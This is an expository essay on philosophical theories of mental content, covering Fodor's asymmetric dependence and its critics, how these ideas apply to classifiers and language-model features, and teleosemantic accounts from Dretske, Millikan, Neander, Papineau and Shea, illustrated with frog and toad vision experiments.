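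Fodor replies that no single image plays this role. People recognise dogs from the front and from behind, by their barking, or from hair on a sofa, and the dog link does not depend on any one of these stimuli. The whole collection is open-ended and united only by its connection with dogs, and Fodor doesn't think that such a collection can figure in a law.

Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge Fodor's reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. In their Stanford Encyclopedia entry, they argue that the variety of stimuli only changes the problem. Even if no law covers all the stimuli, one law may connect a certain doggish look to X and another may connect a certain bark to X. If dogs changed both their looks and their voices, the link between dogs and X would fail, but these two links would survive. If the look stopped causing X, dogs could still cause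 it by barking. So there is no link on which all the others depend, and the theory gives X no content.

The dependence condition covers every law connecting non-dogs to X, including any law connecting retinal images to X. A defender could reply that the look and the bark are only part of how dogs cause X, and so are not rivals to dogs. That fits well with Fodor's remarks about engineering. But to exempt the retinal image, the defender would need a way to distinguish rivals from intermediaries, which is what a solution to the distality problem has to provide.

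### Stars and slow comets

*Thoughts Without Masters* also contains a more general objection, which Greenberg presents separately in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*. Greenberg grants all the laws Fodor posits but denies that they depend on one another in the way Fodor claims.

Greenberg's example is a person who systematically mistakes slow-moving comets for stars. Fodor would say that the comet link depends on the star link. The person can lose the comet link just by learning to tell comets from stars, but losing the star link means changing what the symbol is for, which would destroy the comet link as well.

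But the link between stars and the thought can also be broken in another way. Laws of this sort work through mechanisms, and part of this mechanism lies outside the head, in the light that stars give off. Suppose that thick dust surrounded every star. Stars would no longer cause the thought, but slow comets would look the same and still cause it. If the dust surrounded the comets instead, only stars would cause it. So neither link depends on the other.

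The table of foxes and dogs therefore left out a row. If every dog came to look like a sheep, dogs would no longer cause X, but foxes in poor light still would. That change seems no greater than making every fox look like a sheep.

Someone might object that dust merely interferes with the star law, as a blanket interferes with seeing a dog. Greenberg answers that if every change counted as interference, no law could ever cease to hold, even if its whole mechanism were gone. Another possible reply is that if stars had always looked different, people would have learned to recognise them by that appearance. That is true, but it is a fact about how links develop over time, and Fodor ruled out such facts to deal with cases like Pavlov's bell.

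The objection is even stronger for thoughts that other thoughts cause. Thinking of Van Gogh may make someone think of stars, because of his painting of the night sky. This link runs entirely through memory, so nothing that happened to the stars tonight would affect it. Greenberg concludes that one law depends on another only if the whole mechanism of the second is part of the mechanism of the first, and the laws that connect things to thoughts are rarely related in this way. I think this is the most damaging objection, because it applies to the ordinary mistakes the theory was meant to explain and doesn't rely on electrodes or an unusual kind of stone.

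### Moving the threshold in a classifier

Fodor died in 2017, before chatbots built on large language models appeared. But his comparison of possible cases is in one way easier to apply to a network than to a person, because an engineer can actually change the links.

In the photograph classifier, 99 dogs and one fox activate state D. Suppose that D occurs when a score inside the network exceeds 0.5, and that the dogs score about 0.9 and the fox scores 0.6. If the engineer raises the threshold to 0.7, the fox no longer activates D but the dogs still do. No threshold would exclude the dogs and keep the fox, so the engineer would also have to alter the weights to do that. Breaking only the fox link therefore takes less change than breaking only the dog link, as Fodor's theory requires, so on that theory D means *dog*.

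The method works only because the fox is a borderline case. A chihuahua in a woolly jumper might also score 0.6, and the higher threshold would exclude it along with the fox. By the same reasoning, the chihuahua link depends on the link with typical-looking dogs, which suggests that D means *typical-looking dog* and that applying D to the chihuahua is an error.

Fodor could reply, as he did about small horses, that chihuahuas activate D because they are dogs, so there is no separate chihuahua law. But the network computes D from pixels, and it is hard to see how being a dog, rather than looking like one, helps cause the activation. Similar doubts arise about people. Greenberg suspects that stars cause thoughts of stars only by looking starry, and *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* (2012) raises a difficulty about which properties cause a symbol to occur in someone's brain.

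### Renaming the dogs

In a text-only model, the word "dog" comes between dogs and the inner pattern that occurs when a text is about them. Fodor discussed a causal chain with the same structure. Fire causes smoke, and smoke causes people to say "smoke", so why doesn't "smoke" mean *fire*? He answers that if fires stopped producing smoke, smoke would still make people say "smoke", but if smoke stopped making people say it, fires would no longer do so either. Fire's link to the word depends on smoke's link to it, but not the reverse, so the word means *smoke*.

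That is the right result for "smoke", but the same reasoning makes the model's pattern about a word. If everyone agreed overnight to call dogs "blickets", the model's weights would stay the same, and the word "dog" in an old novel would still activate the pattern. Dogs would no longer activate it, because people writing about them would use the new word. If an engineer instead removed every connection through which the word "dog" affects the pattern, dogs would stop affecting it too, since they affected it only through the word. The dog link depends on the word link and not the reverse, so the pattern means *the word "dog"*. Further training on the new texts would connect "blicket" to the pattern, but that takes time, and Fodor's test is about what happens immediately.

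But the argument assumes that dogs cause the pattern only through a single word. A good model would probably respond in much the same way to "puppy", "spaniel", the French *chien* and "The blicket barked at the postman and tugged at its lead". Fodor can then reply, as he did about retinal images, that the link between dogs and the pattern does not depend on any one text, and that the whole collection of texts is too open-ended to figure in a law.

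Research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supports the view that such patterns are not tied to single words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features, including some for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, though others were specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in the language of the question. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues, had already reported a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it.

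These findings are strong evidence against the idea that each pattern is about one particular word. If an engineer cut the link from "small" to the pattern, the link from *petit* could remain. The findings are weaker evidence that the pattern is about what the words name.

A model's inputs are probably not open-ended in the way Fodor needs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. That number is finite, and a fixed calculation determines which of those texts activate the pattern. Fodor can't reject the set of texts that do so just because it is strange, since he allows laws about shirts and about being crumpled. His better reply is that these texts may have nothing in common except that they activate the pattern, in which case a law linking them to it would be empty.

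Even so, Adams and Aizawa's objection remains. "Dog" activates the pattern, and so does *chien*. Either link could exist without the other, and both would remain if people renamed dogs in every language at once. So there is no link on which all the others depend, and Fodor's conditions don't assign the pattern any content, whether *dog* or *the word "dog"*. The pattern may still have content, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The same objection applies to a person's thoughts of dogs, with doggish looks and barks in place of words.

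The argument from renaming fails for a model that accepts images as well as text, such as Claude 3 Sonnet. The bridge can activate the feature through a photograph, without anyone naming it, and renaming the bridge would not break that link. But the photograph reaches the feature as an array of pixel values, which takes the place of the retinal image. If the bridge changed its appearance, the old arrays would still activate the feature.

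One feature presumably came to serve several languages because people write about many of the same things in English and in French, so reusing what a model had learned from one language would help it predict the other during training. That history is a promising place to look for a connection between the feature and its subject, but how the links arose makes no difference in Fodor's theory. Landau and Keren argue that any account of representation in machine learning must face the disjunction problem. They turn instead to theories that tie content to function, and in most of those theories content depends on history.

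## How can a history of selection give a state its content?

Teleosemantic theories explain error by analogy with malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, which is why we call it defective. Suppose that the state X likewise has the function of occurring when a dog is nearby. When a fox causes X, X fails to perform that function, even if the connection between foxes and X is lawlike. The theorist then has to explain how a brain state can have a function that nobody assigned to it.

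### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but hearts are for pumping blood. In the 1970s Larry Wright suggested that a part of an organism is for whichever of its effects explains why the part is there. For example, biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The philosopher Justin Garson asks how an effect of the stripes could explain its own cause.

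The etiological account of functions ("etiology" means causal history) explains why zebras have stripes now by what stripes did for earlier zebras. Their stripes kept flies away, which helped them survive and breed, and their descendants inherited the stripes. Wright did not accept that "because it does this" amounts to "because things like it did this in the past". Ruth Millikan does appeal to the past, but she denies that her account overlaps with his.

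Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), gave a definition for the parts of organisms. An item has the function of doing *F* if and only if

1. earlier items of its type did *F*, and this contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, and
2. natural selection favoured the genes that produce the item because of this contribution.

Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, by having offspring and by helping its relatives. The heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its thumping meets neither, because the noise didn't contribute to our ancestors' inclusive fitness.

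*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a broader definition, which Millikan first published in 1984. An item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that did something and if it exists partly because they did it. Genes are one way of making copies, but people also copy words, customs and tools, so these have functions too. A second clause covers items that are not copies of anything, such as a chameleon's latest colour.

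Selection in the distant past can be a misleading guide to a trait's current function. The ancestors of penguins had forelimbs that evolved for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection when they assign functions. A trait can still have a function after every member of the species has it, provided that selection continues to remove harmful mutations.

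Some philosophers objected to defining functions by a history of selection, because William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replied that she was not describing what people have in mind when they talk about functions. Her definition is like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which people could not have given before they knew any chemistry. Neander thought it was a mistake to defend the theory by giving up conceptual analysis, which she considered important in the philosophy of science.

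### Functions that an item cannot perform

Robert Cummins had proposed a different account in 1975. On his view, a part's function is what it contributes now to some capacity of a larger system, whatever the part's history. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps to explain how the body circulates oxygen. Functions in this sense are usually called causal-role functions.

The two accounts assign the same function to a healthy heart, but differ on one too diseased to pump. Cummins says that whatever functions as a pump must be capable of pumping, so the diseased heart no longer has that function. On the etiological account it still has the function, because it descends from hearts that pumped. The accounts also differ on clouds. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, which is all Cummins requires, but Millikan points out that clouds have no purpose and cannot be defective.

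A defender of present roles can say that the diseased heart belongs to a type whose typical members pump, but this reply doesn't work for everything. Most sperm die without fertilising an egg, though that is their function, and a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Saying that a part does its job "in normal conditions" doesn't help either, unless we can say which conditions those are. Millikan imagines someone throwing every mouse but one into outer space. Average conditions for mice would then be fatal, but the normal conditions for the remaining mouse would not change. She thinks that to specify normal conditions, we have to mention the historical conditions in which mice's dispositions helped them to survive.

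Cummins's notion of function remains useful for explaining how something works. But if a state has only the functions it can currently perform, a theorist cannot explain error as a failure of function. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that even physiologists explaining how bodies operate use a notion of normal function different from Cummins's.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who call functions "normative" usually mean only that functions allow for malfunction. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump describes the heart's history and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

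### False alarms

A malfunctioning heart isn't false, so malfunction alone isn't misrepresentation. A state can also misrepresent when nothing is malfunctioning. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. If a low-flying aeroplane sets off an eagle call, the caller's eyes and brain may be working well. But looking up at this call has helped monkeys survive because there were sometimes eagles overhead, so when there is no eagle, the call fails to do what such calls are for.

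Papineau supposes that most eagle calls are false alarms, but the practice of calling could still benefit the monkeys. Suppose the effort of looking up sets a monkey back 1 unit and failing to notice an eagle sets it back 1,000. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that only 1 call in 100 coincides with an eagle, and that clouds and aeroplanes cause the other 99. On Dretske's original definition, such a call does not carry the information that there is an eagle. If the call's content is whatever correlates best with it, the call means *eagle, cloud or aeroplane*. On Papineau's theory it means *eagle*, because only the calls that coincide with an eagle keep the practice going.

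Dretske and Fodor both approached the disjunction problem by beginning with everything that causes a state and trying to exclude the wrong causes. Papineau's is a new kind of answer because it doesn't begin with causes. Other teleosemantic theorists do begin with them, and they disagree mainly about whether content depends on what a state responds to or on what the rest of the system does with it.

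### What a state has the job of indicating

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Indicating is the relation he had earlier called carrying information, except that it doesn't depend on what the receiver already knows. A state cannot indicate falsely, but a state whose function is to indicate dogs can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump.

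Dretske illustrated a difficulty with some ocean bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria down towards mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that the bacterium's magnets misrepresent where the safe water is. We could also say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and that they have done so correctly.

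He therefore suggested that only a creature that can learn has states with determinate content. If the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could have the function of indicating. This argument resembles Fodor's appeal to an open-ended collection of stimuli, and philosophers disagree about whether it solves the distality problem. His suggestion also seems to deny content to innate perceptual states.

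By 1988 Dretske had apparently stopped requiring learning for all content, but he still thought it necessary for content that explains behaviour. Suppose that a state X occurs in a kitten when a dog is near, and at first has no effect on her behaviour. A few times she happens to climb a tree when X occurs, and the dog goes away. She learns from this, and X then makes her climb. Learning has made X a cause of climbing because X indicated a nearby dog, and X thereby acquires the function of indicating one. If a fox later causes X and she climbs, X has misrepresented the fox.

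The kitten climbed that evening because the fox triggered X, and X triggered the movement. But X is connected to climbing, and not to purring, because it used to indicate dogs. What X is about therefore helps to explain what the kitten does.

The theory also has a better reply to Fodor's objection about the fox that never appeared during the lessons, since an absent animal cannot explain how X came to cause climbing. Dretske can't fully use this reply, because he still requires a probability of 1 for indication. If X would have responded to a fox in those conditions, it arguably never indicated dogs, so he again has to exclude foxes as violations of the channel conditions.

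Neander's own theory of content, from 2013 and 2017, replaces indication with causation. A visual system responds to red if red things cause it to go into a certain state. If selection favoured the system partly for doing this, responding to red is one of its functions, and the state represents red. The state misrepresents when something that isn't red produces it, as can happen in a colour contrast illusion.

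The light that reaches the eye also causes the state, so Neander adds a second condition to deal with distality. In her formula, a sensory state *R* represents *C* and not some nearer cause, *P*, if

1. selection favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *C*, and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing *R* in response to *P*, it did so because responding to *P* was a means of responding to *C*, and not the reverse.

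Animals evolved to respond to light from objects as a way of responding to the objects, and not the reverse. Fodor's asymmetric dependence tended to favour the retinal image as the content. Neander's condition concerns what responding to the light was useful for, so it favours the distant object.

Selection can favour only responses that a system actually makes. A frog's eye does not respond to the nutritional value of its prey, so on Neander's theory a state in its visual system represents how the prey looks and not that it is food. Todd Ganson objects that requiring a state to respond to what it represents excludes too much, because we judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. Neander offers the theory only for sensory and perceptual states. It could hardly cover all thought, since future events do not cause our thoughts about them.

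### What the user of a state needs

Millikan gives the user of a representation a much larger role. On her theory, a producer makes the representation, a consumer responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. The beaver that slaps the water is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be the visual system and the consumer the system that controls movement.

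Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* gives a simple statement of the requirements for being a representation. A state *M* is a representation if it lies between a sender and a receiver, the sender has the function of producing *M* when the world is in some condition *S*, and the receiver has the function of doing *A* when it gets *M*. These requirements address which states have content at all. Hearts also have functions, but the blood they pump does not serve as a signal that lets another organ act according to the state of the world.

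Millikan finds a state's content by asking what had to be true for the consumer to do its job in the Normal way. The Normal way, in her technical sense, is how consumers of this kind did their job on the occasions that led them to survive and spread, even if those occasions were not typical. Diving helped beavers when there was danger at the place and time of the splash. A splash therefore means that there is danger here now, and it is false if there is none.

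The content of one splash belongs to a system, because a splash at another place or time means danger at that other place or time. Honeybees have a richer system. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance, and the length and direction of one part of it, the waggle run, guide the flight of the bees that watch. Suppose that each second of waggling stands for *k* kilometres. The rule is then

waggle for *t* seconds in direction *r* → nectar *kt* kilometres away in the corresponding direction.

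Millikan uses the term "mapping rule" for the way bee dances had to match the world for the watching bees to find nectar as their ancestors did. The rule gives every possible dance a content.

The dances only had to match the position of nectar often enough for the bees to benefit. They do not have to guarantee that nectar is there, so Millikan's theory does not require a probability of 1 or channel conditions. She also has an answer to the distality problem. The cat's state represents the dog rather than the dog's image on the retina because climbing helped cats when there was a dog below, and the image itself could not harm them.

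But a cat also needs oxygen to climb a tree, so why doesn't X mean that there is enough oxygen? Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that content includes only conditions specific to the state. Oxygen is present whether or not X occurs, while a dog is usually absent when X doesn't occur.

Papineau agrees that content depends on use. On his account, if a consumer responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*, whose purpose is to achieve an end *E*, then *R* represents *C*, the condition that ensures *B* will achieve *E*.

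For creatures with beliefs and desires, he begins with the desires. A desire's function is to produce the result for which past selection or learning favoured desires of that kind, and that result is its content. A belief's content is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. For example, someone who wants food walks to the fridge because of a certain belief. The walk will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so that is the belief's content.

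Papineau appeals to specific functions to explain why a desire's purpose stops short of survival and reproduction. A heart's specific function is to pump, because if it pumps and the lungs fail to add oxygen, the fault is not in the heart. Similarly, a desire for water has fulfilled its specific function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach then fails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems for Papineau's theory. The first is that nobody acts on one belief alone. The walk to the fridge also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether one can walk. Papineau responds by applying the rule to whole sets of beliefs and finding what each belief contributes by comparing the sets that contain it. The second problem is that even a whole set of true beliefs does not guarantee success, which also requires gravity and other things that the person may have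 no beliefs about. The entry says it is unclear how Papineau should solve this second problem.

Selection also can't have favoured certain desires for producing their objects, such as a desire to change the past, or John's desire to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that the parts of these desires get their content from simpler beliefs and desires, and that people can combine the parts in new ways. That seems the right kind of reply, but no one has worked it out in full.

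### Relations that explain success

Senders and receivers are easier to identify among beavers than among neurons. Godfrey-Smith worries that in a huge network of cells, we could describe almost any cell's firing as a signal, as receiving a signal or as sending another one. Artiga thinks this is too pessimistic. Neuroscientists disagree about whether one brain area that responds to faces passes its results to a second area or receives them from it, and they try to settle the question with evidence from patients with brain damage. But Artiga agrees that the simple model does not obviously cover the brain's feedback loops or those of its states that are far from any input or output.

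Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory starts from what a whole system achieves and explains content by three features that tend to occur together in nature. It does not use the notions of producer and consumer.

First, the system achieves some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes only just meets it.

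Second, the outcome has been stabilised, which means that the system produces it now partly because of the effects of producing it in the past. Natural selection and learning from feedback can both stabilise an outcome. Shea adds a third process, in which an outcome helps an individual organism to persist. A review of his book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil more suitable for earthworms. All three processes may apply to a mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food and later retrieves it. Finding hidden food kept this bird alive, taught it to look again, and helped its ancestors to breed. Shea also accepts deliberate design in place of stabilisation.

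Third, the system achieves the outcome through inner states that have exploitable relations to the world. Often the relation is a correlation. If a state in the bird's brain correlates with food at a certain spot, and this correlation helps explain how the bird finds food, the state represents food at that spot. The relation may also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among the inner states match relations among things outside, as the layout of a map matches the layout of the land.

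A state correlates with many things, as Scarantino's measure showed. Shea looks for the correlation that helps to explain how the system performs its function, rather than the strongest one. He calls the theory "varitel semantics" because both the relations and the functions can vary. Two relations and four sources of function give eight ways a state might get its content, and Shea doesn't think one formula has to cover them all. He leaves aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, which he expects to need a different theory.

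### Contents too recent for evolution

Genes cannot have evolved to give anyone thoughts about iPhones. Papineau describes three ways in which recent or unprecedented states can nevertheless have functions.

One is derivation, the second clause of Millikan's definition. A mechanism that evolved to produce whatever suits the circumstances passes its function on to what it produces. A chameleon's camouflage system has the function of matching the skin to the background. If the animal sits on a branch of a shade of brown that no chameleon has encountered before, its new colour has the derived function of matching that branch. If the system goes wrong and turns the skin green, the green skin still has this function but cannot perform it.

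The same goes for a bee dance of a length and direction that no bee has danced before. It gets its content from the mapping rule, which has a long history. Papineau thinks sentences and complex thoughts work the same way. Perhaps nobody had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down, but the thought combined familiar concepts in a familiar way.

But the concepts of a table and a toothpick also need functions, and these are hardly genetic either. Papineau appeals to learning to explain them. When an action brings a reward, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it, so reward plays part of the role that survival and breeding play in evolution. His remaining source of functions is culture, through which people inherit habits and skills without inheriting genes for them. Garson would extend selection further, to cases where some items outlast others without copying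 themselves.

In her account of concepts, Millikan supposes that people have inborn mechanisms for learning to recognise certain sorts of things, such as faces or kinds of animal. When a child meets dogs, the mechanism for animals produces a state whose derived function is to recognise dogs. This suggests why the child has not learned a concept of dogs-or-foxes, which Dretske's appeal to a learning period could not explain. If the mechanism evolved to pick out species, it is supposed to find kinds like *dog*, not *dog or fox*, so the teacher's intentions no longer have to set the standard. This answer requires such a mechanism, however, and would not help with a learner that has only general-purpose habits of association.

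Christopher Peacocke and others have argued that no teleosemantic theory can explain certain contents. Quarks, for example, are everywhere, so no simple account of selection could single them out as what a thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these objections the most serious and the hardest to assess, partly because no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how people think about quarks, democracy or even carburettors.

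### Is a successful response enough for truth?

These theories connect truth closely with success, and critics such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge have replied that one can occur without the other. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream that has dried up, but finds a pool on the way. Its belief that there was water in the stream was false, yet it still got water. Papineau answers that the monkey was lucky. The belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and it did not perform that function because the stream was dry.

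Some false beliefs may be useful because they are false. Suppose that most people overestimate their social standing and that this makes them more enterprising. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, much as large earlobes might help with both hearing and keeping cool. One is to encourage people, and the other is to guide them towards what they want, which requires the belief to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money will be disappointed if nobody likes him. According to Papineau, only the guiding function fixes the content. His reply is consistent, but selection favoured both functions, so his theory of content, not the history alone, picks out the one that matters.

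Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have a more basic objection. They accept that inner states may have been selected because they respond reliably to things in the world and tend to produce certain behaviour. But they think this shows only that such states guide an animal's responses, not that the states have the job of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'", which could be true or false. An eagle call might get monkeys to look up at useful moments without conveying anything about eagles. Hutto and Myin call this the hard problem of content and conclude that content arises only with social practices such as making claims.

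Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two demands in the objection: a state with content must be able to be true or false, and it must represent its object in a particular way, as a person may think of the same man as Mark Twain or as Samuel Clemens.

They accept the demand for truth and grant that adding a function to a correlation may not satisfy it. Smoke correlates with fire, but even if something had the function of producing smoke when there was fire, the smoke would not obviously be true or false. They allow that Dretske's and Neander's theories are open to this criticism, although Neander argued at length that the elements of her theory were enough.

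In Millikan's theory, the way producer and consumer evolved together determines what each signal is supposed to match, so the theory does not start from an existing correlation. A bee's dance that stands for nectar two kilometres to the south is true only if there is nectar there. If the dance is false, its falsity explains why the watching bees find nothing. A confused bee might also dance the right dance by accident. Mann and Pain count this in the theory's favour, because the dance would be true although the producer had not worked properly.

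Burge and Michael Rescorla have said that this kind of matching is not enough for truth, but Mann and Pain complain that neither says what more is needed. John Haugeland was more specific. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Their detector for yellow also responds to a rare pattern of red and green stripes, although the striped butterflies are generally safe to eat. One bird may differ from the rest of its flock, but Haugeland thought that biology gives us no grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow. He argued that the birds could make that mistake only if they were committed to objects behaving consistently, which might lead them to check a colour in more than one way.

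Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment might rest on functions, perhaps ones acquired through learning or culture. Millikan's theory also suggests a more direct answer, that the state that makes these birds turn away presumably means *poisonous*, because avoiding butterflies helped them when the butterflies were poisonous. In that case the whole species is wrong about the striped ones. The mistake is about poison rather than yellow, so it isn't the kind Haugeland had in mind, but his example does not show that a whole species can never be mistaken.

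Mann and Pain reject the other demand, that a theory give different contents to beliefs that the same fact makes true. Suppose Fred doesn't know that Mark Twain was his neighbour Sam Clemens. He is hardly affected when he reads that Twain has died, but he is upset when he hears that Clemens has died. The two beliefs seem to differ in content, although the same fact makes both true. Following Millikan, Mann and Pain say that the content is the same and the vehicles differ, because Fred has two inner states for one man, each connected with different memories. Fodor treated thoughts of water and H₂O in much the same way.

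The reply is convincing if a state's content is simply whatever determines whether the state is correct. Hutto and Myin largely accept Millikan's description of how such signals work, but they refuse to call the matching conditions truth conditions. Mann and Pain admit that the dispute may be merely verbal without the second demand.

Burge objects in part that teleosemantic theories seem to give representations to plants and bacteria, where he thinks talk of representation explains nothing. Artiga accepts and defends this consequence. Peter Schulte would avoid it by requiring sensory systems with constancy mechanisms, such as those that let us see a person walking away as staying the same size.

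### The theories compared

The theories differ both in where functions come from and in how functions settle content.

| Theory | Source of function | What fixes content |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1988) | Learning, which recruits a state to cause a movement | What the state indicated, when this explains its recruitment |
| Millikan | Selection or learning that fits producer and consumer together; derivation for new items | What the state had to match, under a mapping rule, for the consumer to do its job in the Normal way |
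| Papineau | Natural selection, learning or culture; derivation for new items | The condition that ensures that the behaviour achieves its end, which for beliefs is the satisfaction of desires |
| Neander | Selection of a sensory system for its responses | What the system has the function of responding to, by way of nearer causes |
| Shea | Natural selection, feedback learning, persistence or design | The correlation or structural correspondence that explains how the system performs its function |

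The theories also differ on learning. On Millikan's account, new concepts get their functions from inborn learning mechanisms, which get theirs from evolution. Shea holds that learning from feedback can give behaviour a function whether or not the learner's ancestors evolved to learn it.

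## Which of several contents does selection favour?

When something small and dark moves past a frog, an inner state, R, makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The thing is usually an insect, but a moving pellet of the right size also triggers R. Selection kept this mechanism because R helped earlier frogs catch things that were small, dark and moving, that were flies, and that were food. A teleosemantic theory has to say which of these R represents, because the answer determines whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

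The example comes from experiments that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959. The University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* describes how the researchers recorded signals from the frog's optic nerve while they used magnets to move small dark objects inside an aluminium dome. Some cells in the retina responded very selectively to small convex objects that moved into view.

### Five answers about the frog

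For Neander, R represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eye responds to those features. For Millikan, R represents frog food, because the tongue's job is to feed the frog and it did that job only when food was there. For Papineau, R represents a flying insect, because he thinks the specific function of the mechanism that uses R is to catch one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further answers. Nicholas Agar includes every property that helped cause the selection, so R represents small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why these properties often occur together, which makes the content something like *fly*.

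The table applies the five answers to two unusual cases. In one, a pellet produces R. In the other, a fault in the frog's brain produces R when a large, pale, edible moth flies past.

| Theorist | Content of R | Pellet | Moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | small, dark, moving thing | correct | incorrect |
| Millikan | frog food | incorrect | correct |
| Papineau | flying insect | incorrect | correct |
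| Agar | small, dark, moving food | incorrect | incorrect |
| Martínez | fly | incorrect | incorrect |

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports Neander's observation that the candidate contents form a series. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. Neander calls the contents closer to what the frog sees "low" and those closer to what is useful to it "high".

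Martínez describes the choice between them as a trade-off, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that R occurs 100 times, always in response to something small, dark and moving. The thing is a fly on 80 of these occasions, and 76 of those flies are fit to eat. If R means *small, dark, moving thing*, it is true all 100 times, but only 76 per cent of those lead to a meal. If it means *fly*, it is true 80 times, and 95 per cent of those lead to a meal. If it means *food*, it is true only 76 times, but all of those lead to a meal. Moving from low to high content therefore makes R true less often but more useful to the frog when it is true. The history of selection doesn't determine which of these matters more.

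### Stripes that move like worms

Later researchers found that no type of cell in the retina responds only to prey, so they looked further into the brain. Neander relies on experiments with the common toad, including one in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) that compared the toads' behaviour with the firing of their neurons.

The stimuli were black shapes moving across a white background. The researchers made each one by stretching a 2.5 mm square to 2, 4, 8 or 10 times its length. They stretched some along the direction of movement, like a crawling worm, and others across it, like a worm travelling upright. They called the second kind "antiworms". They counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards the shape. The toads preferred the worms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less often they turned towards it.

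To test the neurons, the group showed paralysed toads shapes of matching visual size and recorded the firing rates of single cells. The cells came from three classes in the retina and three in the brain areas to which the retina projects. The researchers then calculated how closely each class's response to the different lengths correlated with the toads' behaviour. With worms, the correlation was 0.9 for every class, so the classes did not differ. With antiworms, it was 0.9 for class T5(2) and between 0.2 and 0.8 for the other five. The 18 T5(2) cells were in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain.

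Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, explains why the toad's T5(2) cells fire most when a shape is long in the direction it is moving. Cells sensitive to worms excite them, and cells sensitive to antiworms inhibit them. This response doesn't depend on whether the thing is edible. A distasteful red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, also triggers the cells and the toad's attempt to catch it. Neander concludes that the state's content is roughly *wormy*, because this is the content that helps explain how the toad's visual system works.

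The experiment is good evidence about what the cells respond to, but two details make it weaker evidence about their content. Ewert and colleagues found no neurons that responded only to one configuration, so even the T5(2) cells, which respond more strongly to worm-like shapes, also respond to others. They also wrote that the firing of these cells reflects, to a good approximation, the probability that the stimulus "fits the category prey". Neander thinks philosophers should choose the contents that the relevant science needs, but these scientists mention prey as well as shape.

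### Explaining what an animal sees and what it does

*How Frogs See the World* also proposes testing a theory of content by whether the contents it assigns fit our best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, rather than our intuitions. That seems a better test, given how much intuitions differ, but it faces a difficulty because there is more than one thing to explain.

Explaining how the toad's brain processes an image requires the content *wormy*, while explaining why the toad has such a circuit, and why lunging is appropriate when the circuit is active, requires *prey*. Collier therefore gives the state both contents. Neander requires a state to have the function of being caused by what it represents. Collier instead requires it to have the function of covarying with what it represents, and the toad's state covaries with both prey and wormy shapes.

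Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what can go wrong if content depends only on use. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. The climbers survive because predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf here, because the absence of snorf is what made climbing useful. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, might not recognise one standing in front of it, and would hurry towards a red flag planted among a crowd of them.

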